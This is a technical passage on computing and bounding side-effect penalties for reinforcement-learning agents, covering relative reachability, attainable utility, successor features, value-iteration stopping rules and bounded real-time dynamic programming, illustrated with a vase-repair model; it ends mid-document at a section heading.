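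Memory can become a problem before time does. The model's 120,000 transition probabilities fit in a couple of megabytes, but a table of all 10^8 reachabilities takes 800 megabytes at eight bytes per number, and twice that if it stores both bounds. A program that checks only one action can avoid the table by solving for one target at a time and adding that target's loss to a running total. But the sweeps for each target compute its reachability from every state, and a program that discards these values must repeat all the sweeps for the next action.

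### Growth with the number of objects

A model with 10,000 states is small. The repair model has four states with one vase and 2,048 with ten, because each vase can be intact or broken independently of the others. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, note the same growth in a test environment where an agent collects objects on a modest grid. With twelve objects, each agent position has 4,096 combinations of collected and uncollected objects.

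Adding ten objects, each with two possible conditions, to the 10,000-state example multiplies the number of states by 1,024. The computation needed for the auxiliary rewards grows by the same factor. The computation needed for relative reachability grows by the square of that factor, because there are also 1,024 times as many targets.

| | 10,000 states | 10.24 million states |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, all targets (transitions examined) | 4 × 10^8 | 4.2 × 10^14 |
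| Stochastic, all targets (multiplications) | 1.65 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Stochastic, 30 auxiliary rewards (multiplications) | 6.6 × 10^9 | 6.8 × 10^12 |
| Table of all reachabilities | 800 MB | 840 TB |

At a billion multiplications a second, the larger model would take about two hours for thirty auxiliary rewards and 55 years for all targets.

Krakovna and colleagues wrote that exact relative reachability "is not tractable for environments more complex than gridworlds", and suggested computing it over a set of representative states. Turner and colleagues contrasted its |S|² pairs of states with their own attainable utility penalty, which "should therefore scale relatively smoothly". The counts support this comparison, but "smoothly" only means in proportion to the number of states, which doubles with every new vase. With forty more vases, computing attainable utility exactly is also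 infeasible.

### What the original experiments computed

None of the published experiments solved for the penalty this way while the agent was learning. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues built up their reachability table from the transitions the agent had seen. After each move, the program updated every pair of states that the new transition connected by a shorter path, which can mean up to 10^8 updates in a 10,000-state model.

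In a deterministic world every recorded path exists, so the recorded values are sound lower bounds. They provide no upper bounds on the baseline's reachability, because the agent may have missed a shortcut. In a stochastic world even the lower bounds fail, as in the example of the lucky first repair. Their update for attainable utility has the same flaw, because it keeps the highest value computed from any observed transition. Under the earlier auxiliary reward for an intact vase, one successful repair would set the value of state C to 0.9 × 10 = 9, although the true value is 6.43.

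Turner and colleagues used Q-learning, which adjusts the estimated Q-value after each step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Each of the 30 auxiliary rewards assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. Training ran for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, so the agent made at most 120,000 moves and 3.7 million updates. Exact computation takes far more operations than this in the 10,000-state example.

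The convergence proof assumes a learning rate that shrinks over time in a particular way. In the experiments the default rate was 1, so each new sample replaced the old estimate entirely. This is harmless when outcomes are certain, but in the repair model the estimated value of attempting a repair would never converge. It would jump to 9 after every success and fall by a tenth after every failure.

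For comparison, they ran relative reachability in the same program. They turned each target into an auxiliary reward of 1 for being in that state and clipped the Q-values to between 0 and 1. An implementer who copies this should clip at every update. With a discount factor of 0.996, an agent that can wait at the target collects a total discounted reward of 250, so a state three steps away has an unclipped value of 247. Clipping only at the end would turn this into 1 instead of the correct 0.996³ ≈ 0.988.

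The 2020 future-task experiments came closest to exact values. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed that each "exact" agent reached the policy that value iteration gives for its reward, but even these agents estimated the future-task reward from a sample of ten goals. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest environment, a box-pushing puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

There they used a universal value function approximator, a neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates how reachable the goal is from the state. One half of the network turned the state into five numbers, the other half did the same for the goal, and the output was the dot product of the two, passed through a squashing function. After each move, the program updated the estimates for ten goals drawn from a store of 100 states the agent had encountered. In the largest puzzle, agents penalized using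 these estimates caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without a penalty. In the two-box version, where both methods ran, the approximation averaged 0.53 side effects per episode and the exact method averaged 0.

The approximation reduced side effects, but it gives no bounds. A small training error on sampled goals does not limit the error on other goals, and the estimate can be too high or too low. The squashing function also never outputs exactly 0, so the network cannot represent a state as unreachable.

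Good behaviour is not evidence of accurate values. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four learned methods on a three-by-four grid. The method with the largest average error in its Q-values chose the optimal action in 91.3 per cent of states, the second-best result of the four. An agent only needs to rank actions correctly to behave well, but a side-effect penalty depends on the size of the values.

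### One policy for many targets

Any policy gives a lower bound on reachability, because R(x;y) is the maximum over all of them. If the policy stays the same for every target, one matrix contains the bounds for all pairs of states. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, and define

M = (I − γP)^-1 = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The entry M(x,y) is the expected discounted number of visits to y when starting from x. The matrix M is usually called the successor representation, and Nemecek and Parr use it under that name. Multiplying M by a vector of rewards gives the policy's value in every state.

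Reachability counts only the first visit. After the agent first arrives at y, N steps after leaving x, its expected visits from then on are M(y,y), discounted by γ^N. Therefore M(x,y) = E[γ^N] · M(y,y), and

R(x;y) ≥ M(x,y) / M(y,y).

Suppose a policy repairs in C, walks from D to C, and goes back and forth between A and B. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, M(A,A) = 1/(1−0.81) ≈ 5.26 and M(C,A) ≈ 3.38, so M(C,A)/M(A,A) ≈ 0.643, which is the true reachability R(C;A). But this policy never walks from C to D, so its lower bound on R(C;D) is 0. Using that bound with the exact baseline values would add a spurious loss of 0.81 for target D and raise the bound on the penalty for breaking the vase from 0.170 to 0.372. Adding a second policy that walks from C to D, and taking the higher bound for each target, removes the error. A policy that picks actions at random gives positive lower bounds for all pairs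 here, but they are loose (0.280 instead of 0.643 for R(C;A)).

Summing only the first K+1 terms of the series gives a lower bound on each entry of M. Adding γ^(K+1)/(1−γ) turns it into an upper bound, since no entry of a power of P exceeds 1. Dividing the lower bound for M(x,y) by the upper bound for M(y,y) gives a sound lower bound on the ratio.

Inverting a dense matrix of this size by elimination takes about 10^12 multiplications, nearly as many as solving all the targets exactly. Computing M by repeated sweeps takes about 5.5 × 10^11, a third as many as the exact solution, because each sweep evaluates one action per state instead of four. The method saves more when a program checks many actions, because the program can store the 10,000 diagonal entries M(y,y) and discard the rest. For each new current state s, it then computes only the row M(s,·), which takes about 5.5 × 10^7 multiplications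 and, with the stored entries, bounds the reachability of every target.

### Grouping targets

Solving for a group of targets at once gives an upper bound on the reachability of each target in it. Let G be a set of states and R(x;G) its reachability from x, where arriving at any member counts. If y is in G, reaching y also reaches G, so R(x;y) ≤ R(x;G).

A lower bound follows too if the agent can get from any member of the group to any other. Let m be the smallest reachability between two members. The agent can head for the group and then go on to y, which gives

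m · R(x;G) ≤ R(x;y) ≤ R(x;G).

In the repair model, let G contain the two states with an intact vase, A and B. Then R(C;G) = 0.643 and m = 0.9, so both R(C;A) and R(C;B) lie between 0.579 and 0.643. The true values are the two endpoints. Unlike merging states, grouping targets leaves the model unchanged.

States that differ only in the agent's position form natural groups. Suppose the 10,000 states consist of 100 arrangements of objects, each with the agent in one of 100 cells of an open ten-by-ten grid. Solving once per arrangement instead of once per state cuts the work by a factor of 100, but leaves a gap of up to 1−m between the bounds. Opposite corners are 18 steps apart, so at γ_r = 0.99 the gap can be 0.165, which is too large for a ceiling of 0.05. At γ_r = 0.99915 it is at most 0.015. Grouping therefore works best at high discount factors, where each solution also takes the most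 sweeps.

A single target may be enough for a first check. The penalty is at most 1 − R(s;s′), as used in the procedure for choosing γ_r, and one run of value iteration with the baseline s′ as the target gives this limit for every current state s. In the repair model, this limit is 0.357 for breaking the vase, about twice the true penalty. A program needs to consider further targets only if the limit exceeds the ceiling.

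### Lower bounds for new auxiliary rewards

Designers may want to change the auxiliary rewards after deployment. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and reuses the value functions from these jobs in a more ambitious one. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, a program can bound the new reward's optimal values without solving the model again.

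*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) provides the method for computing the lower bound. It writes each reward as a weighted sum of features, r = φ·w. Here, the features φ can be the old auxiliary rewards. For a fixed policy π, the successor features ψ^π(s,a) are the expected discounted sums of each feature after taking action a in state s. The policy's Q-value under any weights w is then ψ^π(s,a)·w. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as zero-shot policy evaluation, meaning that a change of reward requires no new learning.

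The optimal Q-value is at least as high as that of any stored policy, so the highest Q-value among the stored policies is a sound lower bound. Barreto and colleagues combine the stored policies using generalised policy improvement, where the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value under any stored policy in each state. They prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored one in every state. If the stored Q-values have errors of up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. To compute only a bound, a program can subtract ε from the highest stored Q-value, which avoids this factor.

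This example uses two auxiliary rewards in the repair model, again with γ = 0.9. The first is the earlier reward for an intact vase, and the second gives 1 for each step that begins away from the shelf. From C, the best policy for the first reward repairs the vase and stays in A, with a value of 6.43. The best policy for the second walks to D and stays there, with a value of 9. If the new reward is the average of the two, the first policy has a value of 3.21 under it and the second has a value of 4.5, so the optimal value is at least 4.5.

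The combined policy does better than either policy alone. It repairs the vase because the second policy would walk from A to B and collect both rewards, and it then follows that same route. Its value is 6.11, which happens to be optimal.

With 30 features and 30 stored policies, a lower bound for one action in one state takes 900 multiplications, compared with 2.2 × 10^8 for solving the new reward from scratch. Building the store requires computing 30 features for each of 30 policies in the 10,000-state model, which takes about 5 × 10^10 multiplications, on top of finding the policies. The store reduces total computation only after roughly 250 new rewards, so a designer with a fixed set of 30 would do better to solve each one directly.

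Reachability does not fit this scheme directly, because its reward stops at the first arrival. Dividing by M(y,y) corrects for this when the policy is fixed. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues define a variant of reachability for large models. It rewards the agent at every step according to how similar the current state is to the target, and multiplies the total by 1−γ_r. They prove that this equals ordinary reachability if the similarity measure counts only exact matches and the agent stays at the target once it arrives. If the agent cannot stay, for example because a conveyor belt carries it on, the variant gives a lower value.

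### Upper bounds for new auxiliary rewards

The upper bound rests on a simple fact about maxima. Suppose the new reward is Σ_i α_i r_i with no negative weights. Whatever policy is best for it earns some value V_i^π on each old reward r_i, and this cannot exceed the optimal value V_i* for that reward. Hence

V*_new(s) ≤ Σ_i α_i V_i*(s).

In other words, the optimal value is a convex function of the reward. Nemecek and Parr prove this upper bound and the lower one, and widen both to allow for approximation errors in the stored values. When several combinations of old rewards produce the new one, a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) finds the combination with the lowest upper bound.

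For the averaged reward in the repair model, the upper bound at C is (6.43 + 9)/2 ≈ 7.71. The stored policies give a lower bound of 4.5, and evaluating the combined policy raises it to the true value of 6.11. The upper bound stays too high because no policy is optimal for both rewards, since one requires repairing first and the other requires leaving immediately.

Barreto and colleagues give their own bound on how far the combined policy can fall short, based only on the distance between the new reward's weights and the nearest old ones. In this example the bound is 20, although no value in the model exceeds 10. Nemecek and Parr avoid most of this looseness by also using the old optimal values.

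They used the gap between their bounds to decide when an agent should compute a new policy. The agent started with 12 base tasks, each rewarding one object on the grid, and then faced up to 1,573 equal mixtures of two to five of them. It computed a new policy only when the gap exceeded a chosen fraction of the lower bound, so lower thresholds led to more policies. The lower bound improved mostly at loose thresholds and then levelled off, because a modest variety of policies already performed well. The upper bound barely moved until the threshold was below 0.2, since it depends on having stored rewards close to the new one. This is a problem for a side-effect penalty, because the upper limit on the penalty depends on both bounds.

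*Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) extends the upper bound to any weighted sum of rewards, including sums with negative weights. Where α_i is negative, the bound replaces the optimal value with a lower limit on what any policy earns on r_i, such as the smallest possible reward divided by 1−γ. For rewards between 0 and 1 this limit is 0, so the negative terms drop out. If the new reward in the repair model is the first reward minus the second, the upper bound at C is 6.43. The policy that repairs and stays at the shelf achieves exactly this value, so the lower and upper bounds are equal.

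*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) lists bounds for other combinations of rewards that need no further solving. If the new reward is the smallest of several old ones at every step, its optimal value is at most the smallest of their optimal values. If it is the largest, its optimal value is at least the largest of theirs. The paper also derives a lower bound for the first case and an upper bound for the second, but each contains the optimal value of yet another reward function. Computing that value exactly takes as much computation as solving the new reward directly.

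Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, remove the gap by keeping the successor features of all policies at once. For each state these form a convex set, and the optimal value for any weights lies at one of its corners. From C in the repair model, two corners cover all non-negative weights on the two rewards: (0, 9) for walking away and (6.43, 5.79) for repairing first. Repairing is better unless being away from the shelf has more than twice the weight of an intact vase. In larger models the number of corners can grow very rapidly. Brantley and colleagues limited themselves to exact computation in small, known environments and said that their implementation does not scale to large, unknown ones.

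All of these bounds require the old and new problems to have the same transition probabilities. Nikulski and colleagues extend the guarantee of Barreto and colleagues to problems where the transition probabilities also differ, and their result reduces to the original when the probabilities match. The extended guarantee is very loose. Suppose the chance of a successful repair falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the reward stays the same. With γ = 0.9, their upper bound on the reused policy's loss is 400, in a model where no value exceeds 10. The actual loss for an agent at C is zero, because repairing is still the best policy. A designer who is unsure of p needs methods that work with ranges of probabilities from the start.

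### Sampling targets

The relative reachability penalty is an average over targets, so a program can estimate it from a random sample of them. Each target's loss lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average of n independent draws differs from the true average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For an error of 0.01 and a failure chance of 10^-6, n must be about 72,500. The model has only 10,000 states, so solving for every target takes less computation and leaves no chance of failure.

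Sampling makes more sense for coarse checks and large models. An error of 0.05 requires about 2,900 draws. The number of draws does not depend on the size of the model, so in the model with 10.24 million states, 72,500 targets are only 0.7 per cent of the total. Processing them would still take about 140 days at a billion multiplications a second.

This guarantee is weaker than a sound bound because it may fail even when the model is right. It also covers only one comparison, chosen before the sample is drawn. An agent that plans against a fixed sample can find actions that damage only targets outside the sample. Covering all 10^8 pairs of current and baseline states with the same overall failure chance requires increasing the sample to about 165,000 targets.

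The same arithmetic applies to random auxiliary rewards. If a designer defines the penalty by 30 particular rewards, computing their values gives the penalty with no sampling error. If the 30 are a sample meant to represent all possible rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a failure chance of 10^-6. Turner and colleagues succeeded with only five random rewards, which suggests that the values of different rewards are correlated. Hoeffding's inequality does not use such correlations, and nobody has proved that they hold in other models.

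## Bounding discounted values when transition probabilities are known

Bounded value iteration keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state and repeatedly tightens both. If the model gives exact transition probabilities and the discount factor is below 1, the gap between the bounds shrinks at a guaranteed rate. The few short proofs that justify the method also provide stopping rules, other ways to find bounds, and a way to leave most of the model unexplored.

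### The update and its two starting points

Fix a target state y and write γ for γ_r. The update T takes a vector v, which has one number for each state, and returns a new vector:

(Tv)(y) = 1, and (Tv)(x) = γ · max over a of Σ_z p(z|x,a) v(z) for x ≠ y.

This is the recursion for reachability, so applying T to the true reachabilities leaves them unchanged. For an auxiliary reward r, the update is

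(Tv)(x) = r(x) + γ · max over a of Σ_z p(z|x,a) v(z),

where γ is the discount factor for that reward. Bounded value iteration then has three steps.

1. Choose a lower vector l and an upper vector u. For reachability, l is 0 everywhere except at the target, where it is 1, and u is 1 everywhere. For an auxiliary reward, every entry of l is the smallest possible reward divided by 1−γ, and every entry of u is the largest possible reward divided by 1−γ.
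2. Apply T to both vectors.
3. Repeat step 2 until the gap u − l is small enough at the states of interest.

Both vectors remain sound because T is monotone. T uses only weighted averages and maxima, so raising an entry of v never lowers an entry of Tv. If l ≤ V, where V is the vector of true values, then Tl ≤ TV = V. Similarly, if u ≥ V, then Tu ≥ V.

The gap shrinks for a reason that also matters for partial exploration. Take a state x other than the target, and let a be the action that looks best according to u. The new upper bound at x uses the average of u over the successors of a. The new lower bound is at least what l gives for the same action, because the lower update also had a to choose from. Rewards cancel, which leaves

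new gap at x ≤ γ · Σ_z p(z|x,a) (u(z) − l(z)).

An average can't exceed its largest term, so every sweep multiplies the largest gap by at most γ. After k sweeps the gap is at most γ^k for reachability, and at most γ^k (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ) for an auxiliary reward with values between r_min and r_max. An update with this property is called a contraction. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves more generally that the error of value iteration shrinks at least as fast as γ^k from any starting vector.

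### The repair model

Let p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and take A, "at the shelf, vase intact", as the target. Repairing is the best action in C under both vectors at every sweep, so each new bound at C is 0.099 plus 0.891 times the old bound.

| Sweeps | Lower bound on R(C;A) | Upper bound on R(C;A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0990 | 0.9900 | 0.8910 |
| 2 | 0.1872 | 0.9811 | 0.7939 |
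| 3 | 0.2658 | 0.9732 | 0.7073 |
| 10 | 0.6218 | 0.9372 | 0.3153 |
| 50 | 0.9054 | 0.9085 | 0.0031 |
| 120 | 0.908256 | 0.908257 | 0.00000097 |

After k sweeps, the gap between the bounds at C is exactly 0.891^k. Each sweep multiplies the gap by the discount factor, 0.99, and by 0.9, the probability that a repair attempt does not lead to A, where both bounds are already 1. The gap falls below 10^-6 after 120 sweeps, whereas the general guarantee of 0.99^k would require 1,375.

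The slow rate occurs, for example, when repair is impossible. R(C;A) is then 0, but the upper bound at C falls by only one per cent per sweep, because the agent can wait in C, which only multiplies the bound by γ. (At γ = 1 the bound would never fall, since C is then part of an end component, a set of states in which the agent can choose to stay for ever.) Searching the transition graph backwards from the target before the first sweep fixes this, if the upper bound then starts at 0 in every state the search does not reach. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes this step for undiscounted reachability, where the two-sided method is called interval iteration.

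For auxiliary rewards, the slow rate is unavoidable if one only iterates both vectors. Adding a constant c to every entry of v adds exactly γc to every entry of Tv, so if two vectors start a constant apart, the gap stays the same in every state and shrinks by a factor of γ per sweep. With the reward of 1 per step for an intact vase, the starting vectors are 0 and 100, so the gap after k sweeps is 100 × 0.99^k and takes 1,833 sweeps to fall below 10^-6. Iterating the upper vector is also unnecessary, since a program can get the same numbers by adding 100 × 0.99^k to the lower one. Reachability is not bound to this rate because the value at the target is fixed at 1 in both vectors.

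### When to stop

A program that keeps a single vector can still bound its error, using the change made by the last sweep. Let v_k be the vector after k sweeps and ‖·‖ the largest absolute entry of a vector. By the contraction property,

‖V − v_k‖ ≤ γ‖V − v_(k−1)‖ ≤ γ(‖V − v_k‖ + ‖v_k − v_(k−1)‖),

and collecting the first term on the left gives

‖V − v_k‖ ≤ γ/(1−γ) · ‖v_k − v_(k−1)‖.

Grand-Clément's version bounds the error before the sweep as at most the change divided by 1−γ. Applying the contraction property once more gives the extra factor of γ.

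The factor γ/(1−γ) is 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999, and a program that doesn't account for it can return values with large errors. Suppose γ = 0.999 and p = 0.001, so that R(C;A) is about 0.4998. A program that starts from 0 and stops once no value changes by more than 0.001 will stop after two sweeps and return 0.002. The rule would have given an error bound of 0.997, which is correct but too large to be useful. With a threshold of 10^-6, the program runs for about 3,450 sweeps, and its error is still about 0.0005, five hundred times the threshold. To guarantee an error of 10^-6 at this discount factor, the last change must fall to about 10^-9.

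Used properly, the one-sided rule is competitive with the two-sided method. In the example with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it takes 142 sweeps to guarantee an error of at most 10^-6 in every state. The two-sided method needs 121 sweeps for the same guarantee (D lags one sweep behind C), but it updates two vectors in each sweep, so it does about 70 per cent more work.

For auxiliary rewards, a refinement of the rule gains much more. Let m and M be the smallest and largest change, with sign, that the last sweep made in any state. Then every state x satisfies

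v_k(x) + γm/(1−γ) ≤ V(x) ≤ v_k(x) + γM/(1−γ).

These bounds are tight when all states change by nearly the same amount, even if that amount is still large. For the intact-vase reward, with values starting from 0, they are within 10^-6 of each other after 162 sweeps instead of 1,833. At that point, states A, B, C and D are all still gaining the same amount, almost 0.2 per sweep, and the formula adds up all the future gains at once.

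The rules based on the last change require complete sweeps, because a small change in the states that a program updated implies nothing about the states it skipped. Two-sided bounds work without complete sweeps.

### Bounds from policies and from inequalities

Lower bounds can also be produced without value iteration, because the value of any policy is a lower bound, as with the stored policies for new auxiliary rewards. Grand-Clément's proof covers policies that choose at random or depend on the whole history. A designer can therefore write a recovery routine by hand and use its value as a sound lower bound, even if the routine is inefficient. If solving for that value exactly takes too much computation, a program can start from a sound lower vector and repeatedly apply the update, using the routine's actions instead of the maximum. Every vector this produces is also a sound lower bound.

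An upper bound has to hold for every policy, so evaluating a single policy can't establish one. To show that v is an upper bound on V, it is enough to check that Tv ≤ v in every state. Because T is monotone, this implies v ≥ Tv ≥ T(Tv) and so on, and because T is a contraction, the sequence converges to V. So v ≥ V, whether v comes from a heuristic, a neural network or a guess.

In the repair model, with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 again, guess v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0.99, v(C) = 0.91 and v(D) = 0.901. Repairing in C gives 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.91) = 0.90981, which is below 0.91, and waiting or walking to D gives less. From D, walking to C gives 0.9009, just below 0.901. A and B pass with equality. One sweep has therefore proved that R(C;A) ≤ 0.91, without any iteration. If the guess at C is 0.90 instead, repairing gives 0.9009, the inequality fails, and the guess proves nothing. (This check is also the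 basis of certificates, and in both uses a program has to control its rounding errors.)

Similarly, if Tv ≥ v everywhere, v is a lower bound. The refined stopping rule for auxiliary rewards follows from these two facts, because adding γM/(1−γ) to every entry of v_k gives a vector that T does not increase, and adding γm/(1−γ) gives one that T does not decrease.

### Policy iteration and linear programming

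Policy iteration computes the exact values of the current policy by solving a system of linear equations, switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats until no switch helps. Every policy it evaluates gives sound lower bounds, and the final values are exact. Grand-Clément shows that the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round, and in practice it often shrinks much faster. Suppose the first policy in the repair model always waits. The first round switches B to walking and C to repairing, which already gives the exact value of R(C;A). The second round switches D to walking to the shelf, and the third changes nothing.

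Each round, however, requires solving 10,000 equations, which takes about 3 × 10^11 multiplications by ordinary elimination. That is roughly 2,000 times as many as all 1,375 sweeps of value iteration take in the worst case. Methods that exploit the equations' many zero coefficients reduce this number, and modified policy iteration replaces the exact solution with a few sweeps under the current policy.

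Linear programming approaches the values from above. It minimises Σ_x v(x) subject to one constraint for each state and action,

v(x) ≥ r(x) + γ · Σ_z p(z|x,a) v(z),

and for reachability the reward is 0 and v(y) is fixed at 1. A vector satisfies all the constraints exactly when T does not increase it, so every feasible vector is a sound upper bound and the smallest one is V. A solver whose intermediate vectors are feasible can stop early and still return something useful. For the 10,000-state model, the program has 10,000 variables and about 40,000 constraints.

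The penalty depends only on the values at the current and baseline states, and minimising only those values gives the right results there. However, the values at other states may be too high, and a policy chosen from them can be poor. Grand-Clément gives a five-state example where the best policy is worth 1/2 and a policy chosen this way is worth 1/4.

Linear programming can solve these models exactly in polynomial time, but for ordinary reachability it is often slower than iterative methods once a model has more than a few thousand states, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024). Value iteration is the natural default for discounted values at moderate accuracy. Policy iteration becomes attractive when γ is very close to 1 and the equations are quick to solve, because its number of rounds tends to depend much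 less on γ.

### Exploring only part of the model

At each step, a side-effect penalty that compares two states directly needs values only at the current state and the baseline state. Attainable utility needs them only at the few states that the action and the no-op may lead to. A full sweep, however, computes bounds for every state. Bounded real-time dynamic programming is designed to avoid this extra work. It builds on real-time dynamic programming, which simulates runs from a starting state and updates only the states they visit. McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon (2005), in *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming*, added a second bound, which makes it possible to prove how accurate the answer is.

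The method relies on being able to update states one at a time instead of in full sweeps. If l and u are sound, they stay sound after an update to any single state. Brázdil and colleagues prove that the bounds remain correct and can only tighten, whatever order the program updates the states in. A state that the program never visits keeps its trivial but valid bounds of 0 and 1.

McMahan and colleagues minimise costs, so the upper and lower bounds swap roles when their method is applied to reachability. A trial from the starting state s then runs as follows.

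1. At the current state x of the simulation, update both bounds and pick the action a with the highest upper bound.
2. For each possible successor z, compute b(z) = p(z|x,a) · (u(z) − l(z)), and let B be the sum of these numbers.
3. If B is less than the gap at s divided by a constant τ (between 10 and 100 in the experiments), end the trial. Otherwise move to successor z with probability b(z)/B and return to step 1.
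4. After the trial, update the visited states again in reverse order.

The program runs trials until the gap at s is below the tolerance. The contraction argument explains the sampling rule because it bounds the new gap at x by γB, and b(z) is the share of B that z contributes. The trial therefore goes where uncertainty remains and never enters a state whose value is already exact, such as the target.

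Step 3 of the published pseudocode uses the current gap at s, which can cause a problem when a starting state can lead back to itself. If a trial starts in C and keeps attempting repairs, that gap shrinks along with B, and the trial never ends. Setting the threshold once, at the beginning of each trial, solves the problem.

The repair model also shows which states the method can skip. Starting from C with target A, a program never needs to visit B, because a successful repair leads straight to A. It does have to visit D, because walking to D is one of the options in C. The upper bound at C therefore cannot fall below 0.99 times the upper bound at D. As long as D has its trivial bound of 1, the upper bound at C stays at 0.99, even though walking away from the broken vase doesn't help reach A. In general, a lower bound requires exploring only the states that one good policy visits, but an upper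 bound requires ruling out every alternative that might still do better.

Discounting by itself excludes few states. A state d steps away can add at most γ^d to the gap between the bounds at the start state, so for an accuracy of 0.001 a program can ignore everything more than 66 steps away at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the cutoff is 688 steps, and many models don't extend that far. Most of the savings have to come from skipping improbable outcomes and unpromising actions.

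Discounting helps with convergence. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) adapted the method to undiscounted reachability and proved that it converges with probability 1 if the model has no end components apart from the target and a dead end. Discounted reachability always meets this condition, because discounting can be modelled as a random shutdown that leads to a dead end, so the agent can't stay forever anywhere except the target or that dead end. The 2024 paper, which corrects several errors in the earlier one, replaces its sampling rule with general conditions. The program must keep returning to the starting state, to every action that repeatedly has the highest upper bound, and to every possible successor of those actions.

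### Reported savings

McMahan and colleagues tested the method without discounting on one racetrack and one grid world, each with two models of random error. The racetrack had 21,559 states. When the car accelerated at random one per cent of the time, the method visited 28 per cent of the states and brought the gap between the bounds within the tolerance of 0.1 in only 10 per cent. Two competing methods visited every state, because the random accelerations made all of them reachable. These percentages slightly understate the method's work, because the run started from upper bounds that a separate algorithm had computed by passing over the whole state space. The reported running times also leave out that pass. Reachability doesn't need such a pass, since 0 and 1 are always valid bounds, but starting from them may require more exploration.

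The savings in the 2014 paper by Brázdil and colleagues are much larger, with bounds that started at 0 and 1. They compared their program with PRISM, a widely used model checker, on three communication protocols and a fourth benchmark, with up to 26.6 million states. On average, their program visited about a thousandth of the states. On a wireless network model with 5 million states, it took 0.43 seconds, while PRISM's fastest engine took 82.9. PRISM stopped when its values changed little between iterations, which doesn't guarantee accuracy, although its answers happened to be accurate on these models.

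How the program picks successors matters when important events are rare. On a model with 17.7 million states, drawing them by probability alone took 10.9 seconds with one parameter setting and 67 seconds with another that made some crucial states very unlikely to come up. Always taking the successor with the largest gap took less than 3 seconds in both cases, and taking successors in turn took less than 7. Side effects are often rare events, such as a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a robot drops what it is carrying, so sampling by probability alone is a poor choice here. *Focused Real-Time Dynamic Programming for MDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2006) proposes another rule, which concentrates on the parts of the model that contribute most to the uncertainty about good policies.

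None of these benchmarks resembles a relative reachability penalty, which requires computing reachability for every target. Each target needs its own bounds and trials, and trials for a distant target may pass through much of the model. Brázdil and colleagues also note that in some cases a program has to explore practically the whole model. Partial exploration looks more promising for a small set of auxiliary rewards, or for a first check with the baseline state as the only target.

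A program that needs values at both the current and the baseline state can run trials from each and keep one set of bounds. McMahan and colleagues suggest an equivalent method, which adds an imaginary starting state whose only action leads to one of the real ones at random. If the two states are equally likely, the average gap between the bounds must fall to half the tolerance to guarantee that each state's gap is within the tolerance. The bounds remain valid after the agent moves because they hold for the model regardless of where the trials began. At the next step, the program can continue from them instead of starting again from 0 and 1.

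If the agent is going to carry out a recovery, it should take its policy from the lower bounds. The upper bounds guide exploration well, but the action with the highest upper bound may be one that the program has not yet finished ruling out. Brázdil and colleagues give an example where the bounds have converged to within the tolerance, but the action with the highest upper bound never reaches the target, while another action reaches it half the time.

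## Bounding undiscounted reachability when transition probabilities are known

With discounting, every sweep of value iteration shrinks the gap between the bounds by a known factor. At γ_r = 1, where only the probability of ever arriving matters, the gap may shrink extremely slowly or stop shrinking altogether. The remedy is to analyse the transition graph before iterating, and for relative reachability this analysis can also save most of the computation. (Attainable utility usually diverges without discounting, so only reachability matters here.)

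### Stopping too early

Quatmann and Katoen give a small MDP in which the best policy reaches the target with probability 0.75. They used PRISM and Storm, another widely used model checker, to compute this value at a precision of 10^-6, and both returned 0.7248. A precision of 10^-8 gave 0.7497.

A fragile version of the repair model shows how such an error arises. Suppose each repair attempt succeeds with probability 0.00003, shatters the vase beyond repair with probability 0.00001, and otherwise leaves it broken. This adds two states, in which the vase is shattered and the agent is either at the shelf or away. The agent can keep trying until the vase is mended or shattered, so R(C;A) = 0.00003/0.00004 = 0.75.

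Starting from 0, value iteration gives 0.75 × (1 − 0.99996^k) after k sweeps. The first sweep adds 0.00003 and each later one adds slightly less. After about 85,000 sweeps the change falls below 10^-6, and a program with the usual stopping rule returns 0.725. The true value is 0.75, because the changes from all the remaining sweeps would add up to another 0.025.

The error bound for discounted values multiplies the change in the last iteration by γ/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it doesn't help in the undiscounted case. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2020) mentions a valid stopping rule for this case, with a threshold that depends on the size of the model and the denominators of its probabilities, but the rule needs a number of iterations exponential in both.

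Stopping early still gives a lower bound on reachability, 0.725, but whether the resulting penalty is safe depends on where that bound is used. If the agent breaks the vase from A, the baseline reachabilities of A and B are exactly 1, so the computed penalty of 2 × 0.275/6 ≈ 0.092 is a sound upper bound on the true 0.083. But if the vase is already broken in the baseline and the agent shatters it, 0.725 is used as the baseline reachability, so the computed penalty is too low.

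### Why the upper bound can stall

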